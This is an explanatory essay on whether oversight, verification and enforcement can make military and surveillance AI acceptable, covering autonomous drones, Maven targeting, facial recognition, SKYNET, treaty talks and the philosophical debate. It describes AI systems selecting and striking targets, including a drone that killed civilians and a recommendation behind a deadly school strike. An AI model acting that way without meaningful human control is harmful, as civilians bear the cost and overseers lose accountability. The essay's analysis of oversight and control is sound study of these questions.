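# Whether oversight can make military and surveillance AI permissible, and how its conditions can be verified

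## The uses in dispute and what it means to permit them on conditions

Armed forces, police and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find people and objects, and sometimes to attack them. The software recognises vehicles in drone images, picks a face out of a crowd, or searches more phone records than analysts could read. Governments are buying such tools quickly. The Pentagon alone has spent tens of billions of dollars on new technologies, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026).

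Some people think these uses are acceptable under certain conditions, such as a person controlling each attack or a judge approving each search. Others think the uses are wrong under any conditions, or that nobody can check whether an army or a spy agency complies with them.

### Four uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) takes nearly the same wording from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. People still disagree about which weapons count, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a field in which no one can agree on what the term means.

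A recent case shows why. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The news site Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes how Ukrainian experts think the drone worked. An operator programs it to fly to a particular place, and stored images of the terrain keep it on course. As it arrives, a small onboard computer searches for the kind of object it has been trained to recognise, in this case propane tanks, and steers the drone into one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that this drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks. The computer was an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars. Running a model on the device itself rather than in a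 data centre is called edge deployment, and it means that the drone needs no radio link once it is in the air.

The account comes from one side in a war. Reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. Still, the physical evidence is fairly specific. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. It is arguable whether the drone was autonomous or semi-autonomous, because a human chose the petrol station and the computer then chose the tank. The US directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Someone could argue that "the tanks at this station" is such a group. Most people who worry about autonomous weapons would answer that the machine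 made the final choice of what to hit.

Decision-support systems, which propose targets, suspects or actions for a person to approve, are far more common today. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications. From this it suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them. It also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike, according to press reports collected by The Decoder. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts at ten times what was possible before. That rate, about one target every 86 seconds, leads people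 to doubt the quality of the approvals, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a given target, since many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared part of the list beforehand.

A person *in the loop* must approve each attack, while a person *on the loop* watches and can stop it. Maven's users are formally in the loop, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately, casts doubt on how much control they have. Boutin argues that someone who receives a target drawn from millions of data points, with seconds to decide, has little information to act on, so their control is superficial even if it looks meaningful on paper. This concern underlies the demand for *meaningful* human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time and authority for the outcome to be their own decision. States and scholars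 disagree about what that takes.

One of the first day's targets in Iran was a primary school in Minab, in a building that was once part of a military complex (Al-Monitor, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October, and AI's role was unresolved. Retired general David Petraeus said only that he believed a human had made the final decision.

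Domestic surveillance raises the same questions. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In December 2017 South Wales Police used it from a van on a shopping street in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, who walked past and was not on the watchlist, sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, partly because the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to send the van.

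The remaining use is the analysis of data that an agency has intercepted or bought. Slides from the US National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015, describe a program called SKYNET. It applied machine learning to the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan to find calling and travel patterns typical of al-Qaeda's couriers. Among its highest-scoring results was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whose work took him to meet militants. The clearest admission about purchased data came from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data on the commercial market. Its staff had searched the American part of that data five times in two and a half years, and the agency did not believe it needed a warrant. Raw location points reveal little until someone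 links them to names, homes and habits, and AI makes it practical to do this for everyone in a database.

Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data about whole populations, not only about people already under suspicion. The Cardiff van and SKYNET both count because they have to examine innocent people to find suspects. A search of one named person's phone records is not mass surveillance, even if AI reads them.

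### The rules of war and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, matter most for weapons. Distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Compliance depends on what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a breach. The rule on precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be. Applying this rule to Minab means asking what anyone did to find out whether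 a former military building still had a military use.

All three rules already bind armies, whatever weapon they use. States disagree on whether these rules are enough for autonomous weapons, and have debated this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes it as a framework agreement with five protocols, each covering a kind of weapon or hazard. Any party can propose a new protocol. In 1995 the parties added one banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, a precedent that campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite.

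The parties decide by consensus, so each has something close to a veto. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the 128 parties from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and the parties will decide its legal force afterwards. Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Most of the governments present replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the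 laws of war, regretted the outcome and renewed its call for binding rules.

### The four parts of a conditional permission

Conditional permission is the position that a use is acceptable only while stated conditions hold, and unacceptable otherwise. Spelled out, it has four parts:

1. The condition: what must be true of the use, in terms definite enough for people to recognise a breach.
2. The overseer: someone other than the user who judges whether the condition holds.
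3. The means of checking: the evidence that the overseer can get, and the access needed to get it.
4. The consequence: what happens to the use, and to those responsible, after a breach.

A complete permission for an armed drone might let it fire only after an officer has seen the target and ordered that particular attack. An inspector outside the officer's chain of command would oversee compliance. The drone and the control station would each keep a record of orders and shots, and the inspector could compare the two. If a shot had no matching order, all drones of that type would stay on the ground until someone had found and fixed the cause, and the officers would answer for what they did.

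Now suppose the inspector and the records exist, but the rule requires only "appropriate" human involvement. The inspector finds a shot fired without an order. The unit replies that a human launched the drone and chose the area, and that this was appropriate involvement. The rule is too vague for the inspector to show otherwise, so the permission is in effect unconditional even though a rule exists.

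Without the inspector, the unit reads its own records. It may do so honestly, but the people who would have to report a breach are the ones the report would harm, and outsiders have no reason to rely on their word.

Without records, an inspector cannot apply even a clear rule, because a crater looks the same whether or not anyone gave an order. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had an unusually easy case because the drone had no antenna and so could not have received an order in flight. A drone with an antenna can receive orders, but the antenna doesn't prove that it waited for one.

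The consequence for breaking a condition is the easiest part to leave out, because everything seems to work without it. But if the inspector finds the unordered shot and writes a report, and the same drones fly the next morning, the condition is only advice. Brian Hudson made this complaint about the Iran war in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). He wrote that the Pentagon is speeding up the path from data to strike, while no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. His article is an opinion piece, but it identifies a precise gap. A force can have a human approve every strike and still have no rule for what happens after a disastrous approval.

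Since the definition includes the word "only", anyone who says that the drone is acceptable because an officer orders each shot must also accept that it is unacceptable when no officer does. The definition leaves open what to do when nobody can tell whether an officer gave the order. A defender of conditional permission therefore has to say whether the army must prove that the condition is met to keep flying the drone, or the critic must prove that it isn't to stop the flights.

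### Bans, moratoria and any lawful use

An outright ban forbids the use whatever safeguards surround it. The CCW contains both approaches. Its protocol on blinding lasers is a ban, and no amount of supervision makes such a laser lawful. Its protocol on mines permits mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves, but only inside fenced, monitored and marked areas, which is a condition. (The protocol relies on the parties' own annual reports and has no inspectors, so its means of checking are thin.)

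A moratorium stops a use until a set date or until some body decides what the rules should be. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to adopt one for lethal autonomous robots while an expert panel worked out a policy. Unlike conditional permission, which lets operators fly a drone for as long as they meet a list of requirements, a moratorium keeps the drone grounded until the requirements exist. People confuse the two because both can involve such a list.

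"Any lawful use" is a contract term at the permissive end of the range. It lets a government customer use a product for every purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. Tech Brew reported that the AI company Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon this much freedom with its model Claude, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Under such a term, the rules of war and the courts still limit use, but those limits change whenever the law changes or a government lawyer interprets it differently. If the Defense Intelligence Agency is right that it may search purchased location data without a warrant, then a company that has agreed to any lawful use has agreed to that search as well.

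### Oversight, verification and enforcement

Public debate often uses "oversight" for anything that might keep these systems in check. The word covers three activities that need separate names, because an institution can be good at one and incapable of another.

Oversight is the power of someone other than the user to see what is done, judge it against a rule and have it corrected. Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule. Enforcement is action to stop, repair or punish a known breach. An overseer needs verification to judge, and needs either its own enforcement powers or someone who will act on its findings.

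The phrase "human oversight" is especially confusing because it can also refer to human control. When Tech Brew reported experts' fear that human oversight of Maven was shrinking to a rubber stamp, the phrase referred to the military staff who approve targets. Those staff are part of the user's organization, so their approval is human control and belongs to the condition itself. Oversight would be someone else's power to find out whether the staff had actually reviewed the targets. An army can therefore have a person approve every strike without having any oversight of its targeting.

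Minab shows that a condition, its verification and its enforcement can be separate. Petraeus's belief that a human made the final call concerns the condition, and even if he is right, it doesn't establish how carefully that person checked the site. The UN mission carried out verification from outside and reached a finding, but it cannot ground an aircraft or discipline an officer. The Pentagon can do both, but it is also the user, and it has not released its own inquiry.

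## The moral argument for conditional permission and its premises

People who defend conditional permission rarely write their argument out in full. It has four premises:

1. The serious objections to military and surveillance AI rest on features that can vary from one use to another, such as error, abuse and a lack of accountability.
2. Stated conditions would remove those features, or reduce them enough.
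3. Armies and agencies can meet the conditions, and other people can know that they have met them.
4. A use without those features is permissible.

If all four are true, a use that meets the conditions is permissible.

The Cardiff facial recognition case partly fits this pattern. The police force could meet the Court of Appeal's objection to officers' wide discretion by writing tighter rules and having an outsider check the watchlist against them. But no rule about the watchlist would satisfy people who think the police should not scan innocent shoppers at all.

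People who want a ban often disagree about which premise is false. Some reject premise 1 because they think machines must never choose whom to kill. Others would accept such machines under strict inspection, but reject premise 3 because they doubt that any army will allow such inspection. Evidence of a working inspection system should change the second group's minds but not the first's.

Premise 2 deserves more attention than it gets, because a condition can remove the benefit of a system along with the objection to it. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no radio link to jam. Requiring an officer to approve the final target would restore the link and make it vulnerable to jamming. The same requirement would cause problems for submarines that must stay silent and for any defence that must react within seconds. A defender of conditional permission therefore has to show that enough of the benefit remains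 once the conditions are met.

### The case in favour of autonomous weapons

Justifying a weapon requires a reason to want it as well as answers to the objections. The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reason in 2010, arguing that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before it fires. It doesn't shoot out of fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave, citing the attitudes and conduct of US troops in Iraq. By that standard, a robot only has to do better than the troops it replaces.

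Critics reject the standard, arguing that a commander cannot excuse the negligent killing of two civilians by pointing out that another unit would have killed three. We expect every soldier to spare civilians because every soldier is able to, even though many fail. The critics have a point about excuses, but armies already send frightened young people into combat knowing that some of them will shoot the wrong person. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, that is a strong reason to use it, though perhaps not a decisive one.

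Whether an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians depends heavily on where it is used. Telling a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle can take knowledge of local customs and politics. Few civilians are present in anti-submarine warfare or air-to-air combat, and a tank's distinctive shape and heat signature make it easier to identify. Arkin's case is therefore strongest for weapons restricted to certain places and targets. Even then, a machine might not recognise that a crippled ship is no longer a threat.

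In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen gives a reason to develop autonomous weapons that does not require machines to outperform people. He starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. Strawser held that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal risk that it could avoid while still doing the job. Riesen extends this principle to psychological risk (trauma) and moral risk (becoming guilty of a wrongful killing). A drone pilot in Nevada is physically safe but still faces both. If a machine made the targeting decisions, fewer people would face these risks.

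Riesen's condition is that the weapon must follow the laws of war at least as well as human-operated systems do on average. His journal paper, *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise covers only weapons that can "reliably adhere" to those laws. He thinks the enemy could benefit too. An army loses only money when a robot is destroyed, so it could order the robot to hold fire for longer, or to use non-lethal force where a soldier would shoot. Riesen concludes that states should keep developing these weapons and should not ban them now, but he leaves open whether using them would be right all things considered.

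He also answers the worry that governments will start more wars if fewer of their soldiers die. He replies that the same is true of drones and of every technology that has made fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons would be worse. This is a fair answer to someone who accepts drones, but it leaves a gap in premise 4, because a weapon that obeyed every rule in every attack could still make wars easier to start. Only limits on the decision to go to war, such as a vote in parliament, would address that.

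Even some prominent critics of autonomous weapons accept that the case against them can be outweighed. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser himself oppose these weapons even if they decide as well as people, because machines cannot act for the right reasons. The three philosophers compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but to whom other people's lives mean nothing. Most of us would not want a state to recruit an army of such soldiers, however well they behaved. But if the machines were morally much better than soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes, the philosophers accept that deploying them might be right. They even grant that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be better than an ordinary one.

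This comes close to conditional permission with a stricter standard than Riesen's, and even that standard may be too strict. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons. It defends preferring a weapon that cannot act for bad reasons over troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, who proposed the 2013 moratorium, asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they save lives overall. He thought a person should deliberate over each death and feel how serious it is. In 2012, Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made a related legal argument that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered the particular situation and judged that it justifies killing. Similarly, a court owes a defendant a human judgment as well as a correct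 verdict. These objections don't depend on error rates, since they imply that even a machine that never hit a civilian would wrong the soldiers it killed.

If Heyns and Asaro are right, premise 1 is false for autonomous weapons, since choosing targets without a person is what makes them autonomous. A condition cannot remove that defining feature, but it can exclude the weapons that have it. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the objection this way in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, where they turn each of three common objections into a job for the human controller. The person must be able to prevent unlawful attacks, because machines may break the laws of war. The person's role must make it possible to hold someone to account, because otherwise nobody may be accountable for what a machine does. And a person must make the decisions that affect people's lives, because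 dignity requires it. A weapon that meets these conditions is no longer fully autonomous, so some people who demand "human control" and some who demand "a ban on autonomous weapons" may want the same rule.

Other philosophers doubt that being killed by a machine is a special indignity. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. Thomas Nagel's account of the ethics of war suggests an explanation. Nagel thought that even an enemy must be treated as a person, so an attack on him must express an attitude to him and not just to the situation. A machine has no attitude to anyone. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is inside, and a mine kills whoever steps on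 it. If the missile officer can have the attitude Nagel requires to the people who die, it is hard to see why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can't.

Skerker and his colleagues answer that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life. An officer cannot pass the resulting permission to attack on to a machine. This explains why a soldier might object to being attacked by a machine. But civilians never gave up the right, so their complaint is about being attacked at all, and they would seem to have every reason to prefer whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes.

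Another version appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt. Opinion surveys have found strong hostility to machines that kill, so perhaps using them expresses contempt too. That may be true today, but attitudes could soften as the weapons become familiar, and the wrong would then fade even if armies kept using them in the same way.

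Dignity is a real reason to keep a person in the decision. But it becomes much harder to defend as an absolute rule if Arkin's prediction comes true, because someone would then have to tell bereaved families that the army had a more accurate weapon and didn't use it, out of respect for the enemy's dignity. The dignity objection is weaker for decision-support systems, as long as the person who approves a target really makes the decision, but automation bias puts that in doubt.

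### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He held that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths. Suppose a machine kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably. The commander sent it out but did not choose its targets and could not have foreseen this one. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can fairly be blamed, nobody should deploy the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a legal counterpart, in which a court might find that nobody involved had the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires.

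A responsibility gap arises only if the machine does something that nobody intended and nobody should have expected. Whoever sent the drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia knew what kind of place it was, and the computer's choice of a particular tank doesn't excuse them.

Riesen denies that it opens even then. In the Blog of the APA essay, he assigns blame according to what went wrong. The operator is responsible if they used the weapon in conditions it was not designed for, and the manufacturer is responsible if it failed to build the weapon to the required standard. If the standard itself tolerated too many civilian deaths, the people who set it are to blame. Riesen thinks this is fairer than leaving young soldiers to carry the guilt.

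Riesen supports the point with a thought experiment. The US military can kill three terrorists in a house, but three civilians will die with them. The decision falls either to one commander or to a panel of eleven people who vote in secret, and either would wrongly order the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks the badness of guilt, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness grows as the square of the amount. One commander with 11 units of guilt then suffers 121 units of harm, while eleven people with one unit each suffer 11 in total.

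This reasoning is hard to reconcile with conditional permission, because an overseer needs people who bear enough responsibility to answer for a breach, and Riesen counts it as a gain when each person bears less. He grants that thinly spread responsibility might make a drone pilot careless, but says that it can't affect a machine. However, it can make the engineers who train and test the machine careless, and their carelessness will affect what the machine attacks.

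A simpler remedy is to assign responsibility beforehand. The law could hold a named commander responsible for whatever a weapon does after launch, much as it can hold the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible for a bite. A commander who accepted the role knowing the risk would have little reason to call this unfair. Criminal guilt for an unforeseeable act would still be doubtful, but the commander could lose the post and the state could owe compensation. Sparrow later acknowledged that his argument was controversial and probably relied on a richer idea of autonomy than many of these weapons require. Lack of accountability therefore seems to be the kind of variable feature that premise 1 describes.

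### A power to watch everyone

Surveillance raises an objection even when it involves no mistakes, because it can give an agency unchecked power over people. Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, argues that people are free only if nobody has such power over them. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this domination. Even if an agency never looks up anyone's movements, its ability to do so at its own discretion means that it dominates everyone in the database.

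The Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data, and its staff seldom searched the US portion. But the agency saw no need for a warrant, so this restraint was largely its own choice. A republican political theorist would say that millions of people depended on the agency's good behaviour.

Kevin Macnish, a philosopher who studies surveillance, gives a reason to be less alarmed. He argues that losing control of information is different from someone else gaining access to it. If you leave your diary in a café and find a stranger sitting with it unopened, you temporarily lost control of it but kept your privacy. By the same reasoning, the agency's few searches reduced the privacy only of people whose records its staff saw.

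The republican objection is about power, so it stands even if Macnish is right about privacy. The stranger in the café could have read the diary, but a stranger with a legal right to read it whenever he liked would be worse. AI also makes "access" harder to define. With SKYNET, for instance, analysts needed to look at only the highest scores. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a powerful AI could produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including those who never said so openly. If only human reading counts as access, a program could compile that list without any loss of privacy until an official opened it. It seems more sensible to say that access occurs once a person or an automated system can act on the result.

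Republicans can give a better reply from within their own theory. Pettit thinks that power, including that of the police, stops being domination when the people under it control how officials use it, through laws, courts and elections. For example, an agency might have to leave the data with a separate custodian who unlocks a record only on a judge's order. So the objection allows conditions, but they must make abuse difficult, and a history without abuse is not enough. A later government could still change the law after the data has been collected, and the only sure protection against that is not to collect it.

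### Why Amodei treats the two uses differently

Amodei would allow autonomous weapons under certain conditions, but not domestic mass surveillance. His January 2026 essay calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines and entirely illegitimate". He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons, because democracies have legitimate defensive uses for them, and he asks for close scrutiny and guardrails.

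He kept the distinction during Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), he refuses both uses, but on different grounds. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Fully autonomous weapons, he writes, "may prove critical for our national defense", but current models are not reliable enough and the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". Amodei says that Anthropic offered to help improve reliability and that the department did not accept.

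So he rejects premise 1 for domestic surveillance. For weapons, he denies only that anyone can meet the conditions yet, so his refusal would end if the models became reliable and the guardrails were in place.

The word "domestic" matters just as much. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Yet he warns that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of someone's life, and that danger is as real for a phone user in Pakistan as for one in Ohio. Privacy alone therefore cannot explain why he draws the line at the border. Domination explains it better, because a government can use surveillance to punish opponents at home and escape removal from office. Amodei similarly worries that AI weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate, whereas human soldiers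 can refuse to fire on a crowd.

The explanation doesn't fully justify the line between citizens and foreigners, though. Foreigners cannot vote for the government that watches them and can rarely sue it, so they have even less control over its power than citizens do.

By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had also distinguished between domestic and foreign use of fully autonomous weapons. He proposed that a court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for them, and that the law should ban their use inside the United States, including by police. Their use would then be conditionally acceptable only abroad. He also wanted to stop agencies from buying personal data for bulk analysis.

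### What overseers could do and what they will do

A judge with an off switch could stop an unlawful attack, but might not do so during a war, when generals advise against it and there is little time to read the evidence. The word "can" in premise 3 obscures this difference between having the power to stop an attack and using it.

Suppliers' assurances often describe what they are able to do. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a technical arrangement that will let the company "independently verify" that the military respects its limits, which include bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. It adds that OpenAI "could terminate" the contract after a violation. Both statements could be true even if OpenAI never noticed a violation, or noticed one and did not end the contract.

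In a well-known philosophical puzzle about this, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine that an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, which is worse than declining because another reviewer would have done the job. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept because he can do what is best, while *actualists* think he ought to decline because of what he will actually do if he accepts.

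A possibilist can complain that actualism lets Procrastinate use his own laziness as an excuse. That complaint has little force when a parliament decides whether to permit an armed drone, because the parliament must predict the conduct of other people, such as officers, inspectors and future ministers. Permission should depend on what overseers will probably do. Parents choosing a babysitter similarly consider how the sitter is likely to behave, and would think it strange to hire a careless one just because she was capable of watching the children.

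The possibilist is still right that a parliament cannot deny inspectors money and records and then treat their weakness as beyond its control, because it sets their budget and decides which records they may see. It should ask how they will behave with the powers and money it is actually prepared to give them.

### How likely compliance has to be

Suppose that permitting a use brings a benefit *B* if the user keeps the conditions and a harm *H* if not, while a ban brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the user keeps the conditions, permission is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. That is more than zero, and so better than the ban, only if

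*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* = 10 and *H* = 90, the threshold is 90 / 100, or 90%. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either quantity for a real weapon or surveillance programme. At a 95% chance of compliance, permission is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. At 80% it is worth 8 − 18 = −10, so the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit even though the use would probably go well. If the benefit and harm were equal, any chance above 50% would be enough.

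Several fairly reliable safeguards can together still fall short of a high threshold. If compliance depends on three of them, each with an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all three work is about 86%. But an inspector who catches breaches early reduces the harm they do. Cutting *H* from 90 to 30 lowers the threshold to 75%, which is one reason enforcement matters even to people who expect some breaches.

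The comparison also overrates the ban, because governments may break bans too, and some people think a ban would be just as hard to verify. If a ban had an expected value of −20 instead of zero, the threshold in the original example would fall from 90% to 70%.

The formula helps to settle who should bear the burden of proof. When the possible harm is nine times the benefit, permission requires 90% assurance that the army is keeping the rules, and a lack of evidence that it is breaking them falls far short of that. The army should have to supply evidence of compliance, especially as it holds most of the records. When a breach would do little harm compared with the benefit, as with software that sorts maintenance requests, it is reasonable to allow the use until a critic finds a problem.

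Many people who think in terms of rights reject this way of deciding because the benefit may go to soldiers and voters in one country while the harm falls on people in another who never agreed to it. Rights are there to prevent a majority from making itself safer by harming others, even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm. In Heyns's view, autonomous weapons wrong their victims even when the army keeps every condition, so anyone who agrees with him has a further reason to reject the formula, which would remain if *p* were 100%.

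Probability still matters on a rights-based view, because every army and police force risks killing or searching the wrong person, and a rule against all such risk would abolish both. But the state must be able to justify the risk to the particular people who bear it. Whether it can depends on whether they share in the protection and whether the state took every reasonable precaution on their behalf. A poor chance of compliance would therefore rule out a use, but even a very good chance would not be enough to make it permissible.

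## Human control as the condition for weapons

Almost everyone accepts human control as a condition for autonomous weapons, including states that oppose new restrictions on them, such as Russia. In the automatic transcript of a September 2026 United Nations meeting, the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate calls human control an important part of complying with the laws of war, but says states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. A government could accept that condition without changing anything it does. How much human control restricts anyone therefore depends on how a rule defines it, and diplomats, campaigners and the Pentagon each word it differently.

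### The competing formulas

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group in 2016, explained that pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompts it is not enough. The person needs accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and must be able to act on it in time. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly describes users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful control. But the phrase doesn't specify how much time or information is enough, so two honest inspectors could disagree about the same attack.

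The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the word "control", and its wording is looser than the campaigners' phrase. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon into an area, and then have no control over what it hits there. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, and the United States told the CCW in 2018 that the term was flexible because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The requirement also applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon that allows for judgment complies even if the officer using it exercises none.

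According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive is stricter about procedure. Engineers must test most new autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review them before development and again before fielding, although those officials work for the organisation seeking the weapons.

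Diplomats in Geneva worked on a third formula. *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is nearly as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate", but the draft also states that this control is meant to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. That purpose provides a rough test of whether control is sufficient. An officer who cannot foresee what a weapon is likely to hit cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians, so the officer's control is too weak in any context.

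In the group's final week of talks, in September 2026, the chair suggested reordering the phrase to "control and human judgment". According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said that the old order could lead people to read it as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment. Delegates could agree on the new wording partly because they understood it differently. The British delegate welcomed the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need. The Greek delegate accepted it because Greece read the text as making clear that humans exercise the control.

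The ICRC's delegate said that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A commander might control the effects by choosing an empty stretch of sea and a short time limit.

| Formula | What a person must have | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Control over the attack, with the information and time to use it | Enough to make the outcome the person's own decision |
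| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A weapon whose design leaves room for judgment | Whatever suits the weapon and the situation |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Judgment, and the ability to limit the weapon's effects | Enough to comply with the law in that context |
| Control and human judgment | Judgment, with controls that may be indirect | Enough to comply with the law, though states disagree about what that involves |

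### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what makes control meaningful. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply similar requirements to a whole system of people and machines.

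Their *tracking* test requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an officer wants to destroy a missile launcher but would call off the attack if an ambulance pulled up beside it. A weapon that tracks the officer's reasons would then hold its fire. A weapon that recognises only launchers fails the test, even if no ambulance ever comes. Tracking depends on what the weapon *would* do, so a clean combat record can't establish it. Testers have to change the scene and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes too.

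The *tracing* test requires a link from the system's action back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and know that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A general who signs for a weapon without understanding it does not qualify, and neither does an engineer who understands the weapon but has good reason to think someone else is responsible.

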